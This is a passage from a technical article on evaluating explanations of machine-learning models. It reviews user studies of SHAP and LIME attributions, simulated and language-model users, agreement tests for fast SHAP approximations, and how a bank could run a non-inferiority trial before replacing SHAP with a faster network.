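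*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports a larger study that included a test of faithfulness. Its 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, none of which was LIME or SHAP. All participants then predicted the classifier's output for new images without heatmaps. On the wolf and husky problem from the LIME paper, GradCAM raised participants' accuracy in the final session from 63 to 84 percent. Several methods helped participants learn how a classifier told two families of leaves apart, but none helped when the task was to tell two kinds of fox apart.

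The researchers measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the classifier's output fell. Methods that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. But the researchers compared only six methods for each set of images, and a correlation among six points has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

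In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to both studies, that the methods differed in more than faithfulness. One method might produce a few smooth patches of colour and another a scatter of separate pixels. People may do better with the patches because they are easier to read, even if the pixels represent the classifier more accurately. To measure the effect of faithfulness, an experimenter has to vary it and hold everything else constant.

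### Changing only the correctness

Baer and colleagues did this by making up both the data and the classifier, so that they knew the right explanation for every decision. They built each example as follows:

1. Draw a curve of 200 points that wanders up and down at random.
2. Add a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, 30 points wide, at a random position. The rest of the curve has bumps of about the same size, so a viewer can't tell which one matters.
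3. Highlight the 30 points that determine the class, with some noise added to make the highlighting look like a real attribution.
4. For a less correct explanation, slide the highlighting sideways until it covers only 85, 70 or 55 percent of those points.

Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback after each, then 20 more without feedback. The highlighting showed where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule themselves. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

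| Correctness | Accuracy (%) | Change from full correctness, in points (95% interval) | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

This is good evidence that faithfulness, which Baer and colleagues call correctness, affects how well people understand a model. The heatmaps looked alike at every level and participants had no relevant knowledge to rely on, so the differences must come from where the highlighting was.

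Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent correctness, because participants' accuracy didn't fall any further below 70. A simpler explanation is that participants were already within five points of guessing at 70 percent, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The statistical test ruled out a further drop of 10 points, but a drop that large would have put them clearly below chance. Between 100 and 70 percent, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and then 8.1, about what a steady decline to chance would produce. Baer and colleagues accept that four levels are too few to settle the shape of the curve.

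The comparison between 100 and 85 percent matters most to someone building a fast explainer, whose errors should usually be modest. It was inconclusive because scores varied more than the researchers expected when they planned for enough people to detect a difference of 8.6 points. With that much variation, they would have needed about 125 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of 6.6 points, and they had 51. The result is therefore not evidence that 85 percent is good enough.

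Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. At 70 and 55 percent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what to do, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even among the 23 successful participants, only 12 described the right rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

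Participants' opinions would have been a poor measure of how well they could predict the AI. When explanations were 70 percent correct, 40 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they could barely predict it. When explanations were fully correct, 59 percent agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in that group, and almost not at all in most comparisons at the lower levels of correctness.

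The bank can't look up its own figures in this table, because an explanation that is 85 percent correct here highlights a region slightly in the wrong place, and that error doesn't correspond to any particular rank correlation or squared error. A network that imitates SHAP on loan forms is more likely to misjudge the size of a score or swap two features. Baer and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so they can't tell whether a 70 percent correct explanation is merely uninformative or draws people's attention away from the right place.

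### Eight versions of SHAP

The 2026 fraud study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues), tested real attributions with 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. It collected 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the details and a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences generated from those values. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

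The explanations came in eight versions, each with its own value function. Amortized explainers of the same design, trained much like FastSHAP, produced all eight, so that software differences would not affect the comparison. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference and 1.5 means 50% higher odds. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. The last column shows how often the explainer ranked the same feature first as a KernelSHAP reference calculated with the same value function.

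| Version | Values used for absent features | Accuracy (odds ratio) | Clarity (odds ratio) | Confidence (odds ratio) | Same top feature as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Mean baseline | Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a real case | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
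| Joint-marginal | Each value drawn separately from real cases | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Conditional | Values from cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 0.53 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. As in the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the estimates cannot rule out effects of a few percentage points in either direction. For the conditional version, the standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 for the odds ratio. If people were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be from about 73 to 85 percent.

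Confidence rose most clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions. The uniform and marginal versions had little effect, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence. The marginal version is closest to how developers normally run KernelSHAP, so the study is weak evidence that ordinary SHAP makes people overconfident.

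The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reasonable cause for concern, but counting how often participants followed a wrong risk score with and without an explanation would give more direct evidence.

The researchers also tested whether standard computed scores predicted what participants thought. These scores included two erasure tests of faithfulness and measures of how stable each explanation was and how much it concentrated on a few features. After allowing for the difficulty of each case, they found no positive relationship between these scores and either clarity or confidence. The zero-baseline version did best when the researchers removed the highest-scoring features, yet participants found it the most confusing. Participants also found the filtered conditional version confusing,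 even though it concentrated most on a few features, which designers often assume makes an explanation easier to follow.

These results are a good reason not to use an erasure test as evidence that people will find an explanation clear. They are much weaker evidence on whether computed scores predict usefulness. No version clearly changed accuracy, so there was no difference in usefulness to predict. Failing to predict confidence is not a fault in a faithfulness test, because a bank shouldn't want its officers to be more confident unless they are also more often right.

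### Errors in the networks

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues state that their networks reproduced the KernelSHAP references with high fidelity, and they conclude that the versions differ because of their value functions, not approximation errors. The last column of the table supports this for only some versions. The network ranked a different feature first than its reference did in almost half of the explanations for the counterfactual version and more than a third for the conditional version. Even the closest networks disagreed with their references in about one explanation in ten.

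The explanations from the two least accurate networks raised confidence the most. Participants in the "conditional" condition often saw something other than conditional Shapley values, so the rise in confidence could come from the value function, the network's errors or both. Across all eight versions, the correlation between agreement with the reference and confidence is about −0.7, but this is entirely due to the two versions with the least accurate networks, and the other six show no relationship.

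Some of the disagreement may come from the references themselves. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that conditional values are difficult to estimate and counterfactual values are highly variable, and near-ties between features could add to the problem. Running the reference twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling noise.

Accuracy was no worse with the two least accurate networks, whose odds ratios were 0.99 and 1.02. This doesn't show that approximation errors are harmless, because the correct Shapley values might not have helped anyone either.

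No participants saw the KernelSHAP values themselves, which would have been necessary to distinguish between the two explanations. A search of arXiv preprints found no experiment that showed exact Shapley values to one group and a fast approximation to another, though one may have appeared in a journal that the search didn't cover.

The experiment need not be very large. With applicants chosen at random, detecting a fall in officers' accuracy from 72 to 70 percent would take the roughly 8,000 decisions per set of scores mentioned earlier. But suppose the network and the exact method rank the same feature first for 80 percent of applicants, and officers decide differently only when the top feature changes. The whole loss then comes from the other 20 percent, for whom accuracy would fall from 72 to 62 percent. An experiment with only those applicants would need about 340 decisions per set of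 scores. The developers could identify these applicants by computer before recruiting anyone.

### Training a model to take the participant's place

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduced a way of screening explanations called SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. A machine-learning model plays the part of the participant:

1. Choose a task with known answers, such as deciding whether past orders were fraudulent.
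2. For each case, collect everything a participant would see, including the explanation.
3. Train a model to give the right answer from that information.
4. Test it on new cases, and compare the result with that of a model trained without explanations.

If the model trained in SimEvals does better with an explanation, the explanation makes useful information easier to find. People may still overlook or misunderstand that information, and SimEvals is not designed to imitate human reasoning. In experiments on three tasks, people did significantly better with the explanations that SimEvals identified as promising than with the others.

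Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from SHAP scores, but a model trained on a thousand cases is far from ideal and can benefit if the scores highlight the few features that matter.

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the method on Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud experiment. For each kind of explanation, they trained a random forest on 1,000 orders and tested it on the 500 orders that the analysts had judged with that explanation. The table gives percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

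| Information shown | Fraud model alone | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and score | 13.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 10.9 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Details, score and LIME | 16.4 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

No explanation significantly improved the results of either the simulated user or the analysts. Martin and colleagues count this match as initial evidence for SimEvals. The evidence is weak, because two imprecise experiments will often both fail to find an effect. For the simulated user without explanations, the 90 percent interval runs from 4.7 to 12.7, which covers every other figure in its column.

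The rankings don't match well either. The simulated user lost less revenue with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with no explanation, while the analysts did best with no explanation. Both did worst with LIME, but every row used a different set of orders. The fraud model, which doesn't use explanations, also lost the most on the orders used for LIME, so those orders may have been harder.

Martin and colleagues tested how well the simulated user's output predicted whether an analyst would call a particular order fraudulent. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The fraud model's own risk score did about equally well, at 0.70 to 0.73, so the simulation was no better a predictor than the score the bank or retailer would already have.

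A simulated user can also ignore the explanation and copy the risk score, which Martin and colleagues call parroting. They ruled this out because the simulated users with explanations lost less revenue than the fraud model did. But the simulated user without explanations also beat the fraud model, by 9.7 to 13.3, so the improvement could have come from the details of the order alone.

Simulations are still an easy way to find ideas worth testing. When Martin and colleagues removed the order details, leaving only the score and the explanation, the simulated user's regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter. It rose from 8.1 to 9.7 with SHAP and from 10.3 to 15.2 with LIME, which tended to list the same feature repeatedly. Analysts might therefore work faster by reading only the six features in a TreeInterpreter or SHAP explanation instead of all 112. The researchers asked analysts which features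 they considered important but didn't test this, and they stress that simulations can't replace user studies.

### Simulating properties instead of methods

If LIME beats a rival method in an experiment, the result does not show why it won or whether it would win again at a different task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) therefore used simulated users to compare properties of explanations instead of named methods, in a procedure they call XAIsim2real.

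They first constructed four types of feature attributions. One was as faithful as possible. The others were as faithful as they could be while also being sparse (using few features), robust (staying nearly the same for similar inputs), or both. The simulated user was a small decision tree that learned from ten examples, read numbers rounded to one digit, and could check at most two things before answering. A second version imitated someone in a hurry by using only the two largest attributions to work out what the model would do.

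The simulated users did three tasks, and the best type of explanation depended on the task. Faithful attributions were best for detecting whether a model had used a forbidden feature. Robust ones were best for predicting whether its output would rise or fall if one input changed. For forward simulation, faithful and sparse attributions worked equally well, except that sparse ones worked better when the user was in a hurry.

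Nofshin and colleagues then tested 17 such predictions on 156 people, who had to pass a comprehension check first. The tasks involved giving medical treatment to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Seven of the 17 predicted differences were statistically significant, and none was significant in the opposite direction. All five predictions about time pressure failed. When they looked only at the top half of participants in each group, 13 of the 17 predictions held.

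The paper's abstract says the procedure accurately predicts "user preferences", but the experiment measured only how many of 30 questions people answered correctly. A success rate of 7 out of 17 is modest. The typical group had about ten people, so some true differences probably went undetected. The figure of 13 makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the top half using the same scores they then compared. This removed much of the variation that makes a difference hard to confirm.

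Among the better participants, those given robust attributions predicted the effect of a change more accurately than those given faithful ones. The robust attributions described the model's overall trend and left out small local variations. This result matters for the bank's argument because it suggests that the most faithful explanation isn't always the most useful. However, some participants succeeded by ignoring the attributions, which hardly changed from case to case, and working out the rule from the examples, so their accuracy doesn't show that the attributions were informative.

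### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions and explanations as a person, so it is an obvious candidate for a simulated user. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a language model can do well at forward simulation without using the explanations much.

In one study, language models read a description of a text-classification task, such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography. In most conditions, they also saw examples of the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations. They then had to predict the classifier's output for new texts. The explanations were LIME's word scores, lists of concepts found inside the classifier, or reasons written by another language model.

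The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true answer would match it about 50 percent of the time. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, matched it more than 70 percent of the time. Even if the language model matched every correct prediction, it must also have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The most likely reason is that both make the same errors on ambiguous texts.

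Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four language models tested, and the fourth showed no such pattern. Most individual predictions stayed the same. Telling the models to imitate the classifier generally made them perform worse. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mainly solved the classification task themselves. Explanations helped most when the task was difficult, as with texts that might express either anger or annoyance. The researchers don't claim that the models never used the explanations. The explanations may also have contained little the models could use.

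An earlier version of the test tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the language model had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. To check this remedy, Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" when the classifier's answer is "surgeon". It doesn't show how the classifier reached its answer, but it beat every other concept-based explanation they tested because it revealed what the labels meant. Real explanations can also score higher this way if they contain words associated with a class.

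The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models might behave differently. They might be better at imitating a flawed classifier, but they would also produce more of the right answers on their own. Poché and colleagues tested no human participants, so their results don't show whether language models and people would rank the explanations the same way.

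People can take the same shortcut. Participants in the image studies could recognise many of the objects, and those in Jalali and colleagues' pilot relied on what they already knew about housing. At the bank, a language model or a loan officer who knows that missed payments are a bad sign could predict most of the model's refusals without looking at the SHAP scores. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the model gets wrong, using several language models, and always testing an explanation that reveals only the label. This last control serves as a placebo. If another explanation scores no higher, its score may come from the label alone.

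## What a method that approximates LIME or SHAP can claim

The bank's developers could make any of four claims about their network. The table lists them in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What agreement with SHAP contributes |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates a named set of Shapley values at lower cost | Error against exact or converged values, and computing time including training | Most of the evidence |
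| Its scores are faithful to the lending model | Experiments on the model, such as removing features | A limit on how far its test results can differ from SHAP's |
| Officers understand the model better with it | Forward simulation, compared with officers who see no explanation | Nothing, unless SHAP has already helped similar people with a similar task |
| Officers decide better with it | Decisions on real applications, compared with officers who see only the model's score | The same |

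Developers who have compared their network only with SHAP can claim only that it estimates SHAP values, and they have to specify which ones. For example, they could say that the network estimates the marginal Shapley values of the predicted chance of repayment, relative to 1,000 past applicants, in five milliseconds instead of two minutes. Saying only that it is "close to SHAP" would be too vague to check. Developers of a method that approximates LIME would need to state the kernel width, the number of samples, the complexity penalty and how LIME fills in absent features.

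### What an agreement test measures

Write $t$ for the exact scores that the developers want, $r$ for the reference scores they can compute, and $c$ for the copy's scores. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|c-t\|\;\le\;\|c-r\|+\|r-t\|$$

The distance from the copy $c$ to the truth $t$ is at most the copy's distance from the reference $r$ plus the reference's distance from the truth. An agreement test measures only the first of these two terms, $\|c-r\|$. The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, $\|c-t\|\ge\|r-t\|-\|c-r\|$, so a close copy of an inaccurate reference must also be inaccurate.

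Take the patient with a fever and a cough, whose exact Shapley values are 5 and 5. Suppose the reference averages ten random orders and, by chance, fever comes first in seven of them. The reference scores are then 7 and 3. Two networks try to match them:

| Scores | Fever | Cough | Distance from reference | Distance from exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Network A | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
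| Network B | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.55 | 0.28 |

Network A scores better on the agreement test, although Network B is more than seven times closer to the exact values. This can happen in practice because, as Covert and colleagues found, a network trained on noisy estimates can be more accurate than the estimates. Anyone who graded such a network against a single noisy estimate would count part of its improvement as error.

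With many patients, the developers can correct for this noise if it is unbiased and independent of the network's errors. They run the reference twice on each patient, then subtract half the average squared difference between the two runs from the copy's average squared error against one run. For example, if the copy's error against one run is 0.012 and the two runs differ by 0.016, each run has an error of 0.008 against the exact values and the copy has an error of 0.004. A copy that is as close to one run as a second run would be is as accurate as a single run.

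This correction doesn't remove bias, and a biased reference can look very stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a common shortcut that replaces the background data with cluster averages. On records of 45,000 borrowers, the shortcut made SHAP's scores much more repeatable. But the scores were three to eight times as far from the full-background scores as those calculated with randomly chosen borrowers. For one type of model, a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than a set threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent with random borrowers. A network trained to reproduce the cluster-based scores could match them almost perfectly and still estimate the wrong quantity.

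A learned value function can also introduce errors. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to rank and discard pieces of context, distinguishes sampling error from the error of a network trained to approximate the value function. If that network's output is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for every subset, each Shapley value is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, because it averages differences between two outputs. For example, if FastSHAP's surrogate network stays within one percentage point of the intended output, the scores can be off by as much as two points.

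Researchers don't agree on what $t$ should be for the claim of faithfulness. The reference's distance from the truth then includes any mismatch between SHAP's definition and the bank's question, and more sampling can't reduce that mismatch.

### When a small error changes the top feature

Suppose that the reference gives an applicant's three features scores of 0.30 for missed payments, 0.28 for existing debt and 0.05 for time in the current job. The copy gives 0.28, 0.30 and 0.05. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when they are in identical proportions, is

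$$\frac{0.30\times0.28+0.28\times0.30+0.05^2}{0.30^2+0.28^2+0.05^2}=\frac{0.1705}{0.1709}\approx 0.998$$

The mean squared error is about 0.0003, and the two methods share their top two features, but the copy ranks existing debt first and the reference ranks missed payments first. This difference matters if the bank's letter gives only the main reason for refusal, but probably not if an officer sees a bar chart with two nearly equal bars.

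The top feature can't change if every score's error is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. Here the gap is 0.02, so errors below 0.01 wouldn't change it. The bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* implies that if the gap is half as large, guaranteeing the same top features takes about four times as many random orders. If the value function might be wrong by a quarter of the gap or more, the bound can't guarantee the top features with any number of orders. Developers could make the display safer by marking two features as tied when their scores differ by less than the copy's usual error.

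Distance measures can miss such changes completely. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and people. In one example, a model confidently refused a credit applicant. In one run, the three main reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and in another they were savings, checking account and credit history.

Two runs explaining a neural network ranked different features first 42.9 percent of the time on the records of 45,000 borrowers, but the Euclidean distance between the two explanations almost never crossed the researchers' threshold for disagreement. The 1,024 evaluations allowed were enough to cover every subset of the ten features, so most of the disagreement probably came from the 100 borrowers that each run used to fill in absent features. Choosing those borrowers better reduced the rate of different top features to 32 percent, which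 is still high.

These reruns also show how closely a copy could match a single run. For each borrower, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average score over five runs. That feature came first in 70.2 percent of individual runs, so a copy that always ranked it first would match a single run's top feature only about 70 percent of the time. On two smaller datasets, the figure was 96 to 97 percent. A 70 percent match could therefore be almost as good as possible on the first dataset but poor on the other two.

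### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It covers most of what a reader needs to reproduce a set of scores, but they did not design it specifically for methods that approximate other methods. The table compares the checklist with what developers of a fast approximation should report.

| Subject | On the 2026 checklist | Also needed for a fast copy |
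|---|---|---|
| Target | Model and output, features, background data, value function | The reference method's settings and the copy's training data |
| Reference | Number of samples, random seeds, variance and convergence where feasible | Disagreement between two runs of the reference |
| Error | An error budget for the approximation | Error in the worst cases and on unfamiliar inputs |
| Order of features | No item | How often the copy and the reference have the same top feature |
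| Faithfulness | A sanity check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | The same faithfulness test on the copy and the reference |
| People | No item | A user study if the claim is about people |

Such a report can be short. In their sample entry for TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey specify 14 features, 1,000 background records and the marginal value function. They report no sampling error, because TreeSHAP is exact, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. The bank's network would need a longer entry, because its error depends on both its training and the applicant.

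Comparing two runs of the reference method gives a baseline for noise. Patel found that rerunning LIME changed the feature rankings more than replacing exact ages with bins did. Without that baseline, a developer testing an approximation of LIME might blame the approximation for differences that also occur between runs of LIME itself.

Reports of a method's error should also give figures for the worst 5 or 10 percent of cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this after blending fast and sampled scores for the riskiest fifth of Yelp reviews. Word rankings were more accurate in the worst 4 percent of explanations than they had been in the worst 10 percent before blending.

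Unfamiliar inputs need a separate test. Covert and colleagues found that their network also worked well on photographs it had not trained on. The bank could test the same ability on a random set of new applicants, but that set might include very few self-employed people or recent immigrants. The developers could leave such a group out of the training data and measure how much the error grows for it. This would indicate what might happen when the bank enters a new market.

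Some standard checks are less informative for an amortized explainer. One confirms that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. FastSHAP's correction forces them to, so even badly wrong scores pass. Another is the model-randomization check, in which researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers and expect the explanation to change. The bank's explainer reads only the applicant's form, so its scores would stay the same if the lending model's weights were randomized. The developers would have to retrain the explainer on the randomized model, which would test their training method rather than the finished explainer. They also need to retrain it whenever the bank updates its lending model, or officers will see explanations of a model that the bank no longer uses.

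A direct faithfulness test avoids relying on SHAP as the correct answer. One option is infidelity, which compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. With $I$ as a random change to the input and $\phi$ as the scores, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower values are better. Sarpong and Commey point out that small random changes test something different from removing whole features. Developers should therefore choose the changes before they see the results, and they should use more than one test. Tomsett and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, found that popular measures of faithfulness often rank methods differently.

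Running each test on both the approximation and the reference shows whether the approximation's errors matter for that test. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' removal test on Yelp reviews, blending scores for 60 percent of the reviews brought the results close to those of the slow reference for the most important 30 percent of words. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a high correlation with the reference, because the removal test measures the classifier's own behaviour.

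The checklist has no item for user studies, although Sarpong and Commey recommend evaluation with domain experts in high-stakes fields. This omission is reasonable because the checklist covers how to compute and interpret scores, but a developer could complete all ten items and still have no evidence that the scores help anyone.

### When a copy needs its own user study

Suppose a copy reproduces SHAP's scores exactly and the bank displays them in the same way. Officers couldn't tell the two apart, so every experiment with SHAP would have had the same result with the copy, apart from chance. All the evidence about SHAP therefore applies to the copy, including the null results with fraud analysts, and the copy's developers can't cite only the favourable experiments. The evidence holds only for value functions, displays, tasks and users similar to those in the experiments.

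Real copies make errors, and the developers can measure how often officers would see those errors. Suppose officers see the four largest scores, rounded to whole percentage points. The developers produce this display with both SHAP and the copy for a large random sample of applicants, and count how many displays differ. When the displays are identical, an officer is equally likely to make the right decision with either method. So if 3 percent of the displays differ, the bank knows without testing any officers that their accuracy can differ by at most 3 percentage points between the two methods, even if every changed display turns a right decision into a wrong one.

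This reasoning assumes that officers judge each application separately, but a few absurd explanations might make them distrust all the others. It also sets a demanding standard for current networks. Even the most accurate explainers in the 2026 fraud study put a different feature first about a tenth of the time, and counting other differences in their displays would raise that share.

Developers therefore do not need a new user study if they claim only to compute known scores faster, they keep the display the same, and they show that visible changes are rare enough. A library that speeds up KernelSHAP would normally meet these conditions, as would a new version of the bank's network that differs from the tested version only in the third decimal place.

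The developers do need a user study if they change the display, for example by replacing a chart with sentences or showing two features instead of six. They also need one if they claim, without relevant evidence from SHAP, that officers understand or decide better, or if the copy's errors often change what officers see. Baer and colleagues' result for explanations that were 85 percent correct was inconclusive, so researchers can't yet name a level of error that is safe for every task.

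Speed alone may justify a user study, because experiments with the slow version wouldn't have tested how officers use instant explanations. If officers had to wait two minutes for each SHAP explanation, they might request one only for difficult applications. With instant explanations, they might open one every time, and they might rely on them more or stop reading them carefully.

### Testing that the copy is not much worse

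The bank may want to replace SHAP with the faster network without claiming any improvement for officers. An ordinary experiment is poorly suited to supporting that decision. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant difference isn't evidence that two methods are equivalent. It recommends setting a margin, the largest loss the researchers would accept, before collecting data.

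A non-inferiority trial uses such a margin to test whether a new treatment is unacceptably worse than an existing one. The researchers start from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, and they need data strong enough to reject it. The bank's trial could work as follows:

1. Choose past loans whose outcomes are known, and count a decision as correct if it matches the outcome.
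2. Set a margin, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy.
3. Randomly assign officers to see SHAP's scores, the copy's scores or only the model's prediction.
4. Subtract the accuracy with the copy from the accuracy with SHAP, and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference.
5. Accept the copy as non-inferior if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

Using only the upper end makes this a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for planning clinical trials, gives the formula for the number of decisions in each group. If the true accuracy $p$ is the same with both methods and the margin is $d$,

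$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 2.5 percent test and an 80 percent chance of success. With $p=0.70$ and $d=0.05$, the formula gives about 1,320 independent decisions per group.

Suppose the officers are right 70 percent of the time with SHAP and 69 percent with the copy. The interval for the loss in accuracy runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the copy passes. If accuracy with the copy is 67 percent, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points and the copy fails. Neither difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

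Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because some officers are consistently better than others. If each officer makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between two decisions by the same officer is $\rho$, the required number of decisions is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,570 decisions from 129 officers. A smaller bank could have every officer use both methods on different applicants, which would largely remove differences in skill from the comparison.

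The margin is the hardest choice. A margin of five points would not be unusual in medicine. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among the 58 trials that compared proportions, and the middle half used margins between 3 and 10. But the margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the existing treatment. If SHAP raises officers' accuracy from 66 to 70 percent, their accuracy with a copy could be 65.5 percent and still be within a five-point margin, although they would do better with no explanation at all.

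The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) addresses this problem for drug trials. Two drugs may perform alike because both work or because neither does, so the FDA requires a reason to believe that the older drug worked in the trial. The margin can't exceed the older drug's whole effect, and is usually smaller so that the new drug keeps a worthwhile share of the benefit. If the bank wanted to keep at least half of a four-point benefit from SHAP, it would need a margin of two points and about 8,240 decisions per group.

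The older treatment's benefit is uncertain. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe a cautious method that bases the margin on the lower end of the benefit's confidence interval. When Hase and Bansal's students used LIME on census data, the gain was 11.3 points, but the interval started at about 2. Even a trial with the same task and similar students could therefore use a margin of no more than about two points under this method. SHAP had no demonstrated benefit for the fraud analysts, so no margin would be justified. If a trial showed that a copy was as good as SHAP, the retailer still wouldn't know whether to use either one.

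The developers can get by with fewer decisions if they test only applicants whose displays differ. If those are a fifth of all applicants, the two-point margin becomes a 10-point margin among them, which requires about 330 decisions per group instead of 8,240. The bank should still ask whether a 10-point loss is acceptable for those applicants.

Schumi and Wittes warn that careless trials make non-inferiority easier to show. Officers who ignore the explanations will be equally accurate with SHAP and the copy, however bad the copy is. The group that sees only the model's prediction guards against this. If SHAP doesn't improve on the prediction alone, a small difference between SHAP and the copy is no evidence that the copy is useful. Showing that SHAP improves on the prediction alone may take more officers than comparing SHAP with the copy.

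They also describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was tested against. The bank could have the same problem if it trained a second network to imitate the first and a third to imitate the second. With a five-point margin each time, the third could be almost 15 points worse than SHAP even though every network passed its test. The bank should therefore compare each new network with SHAP itself, calculated as accurately as is practical.
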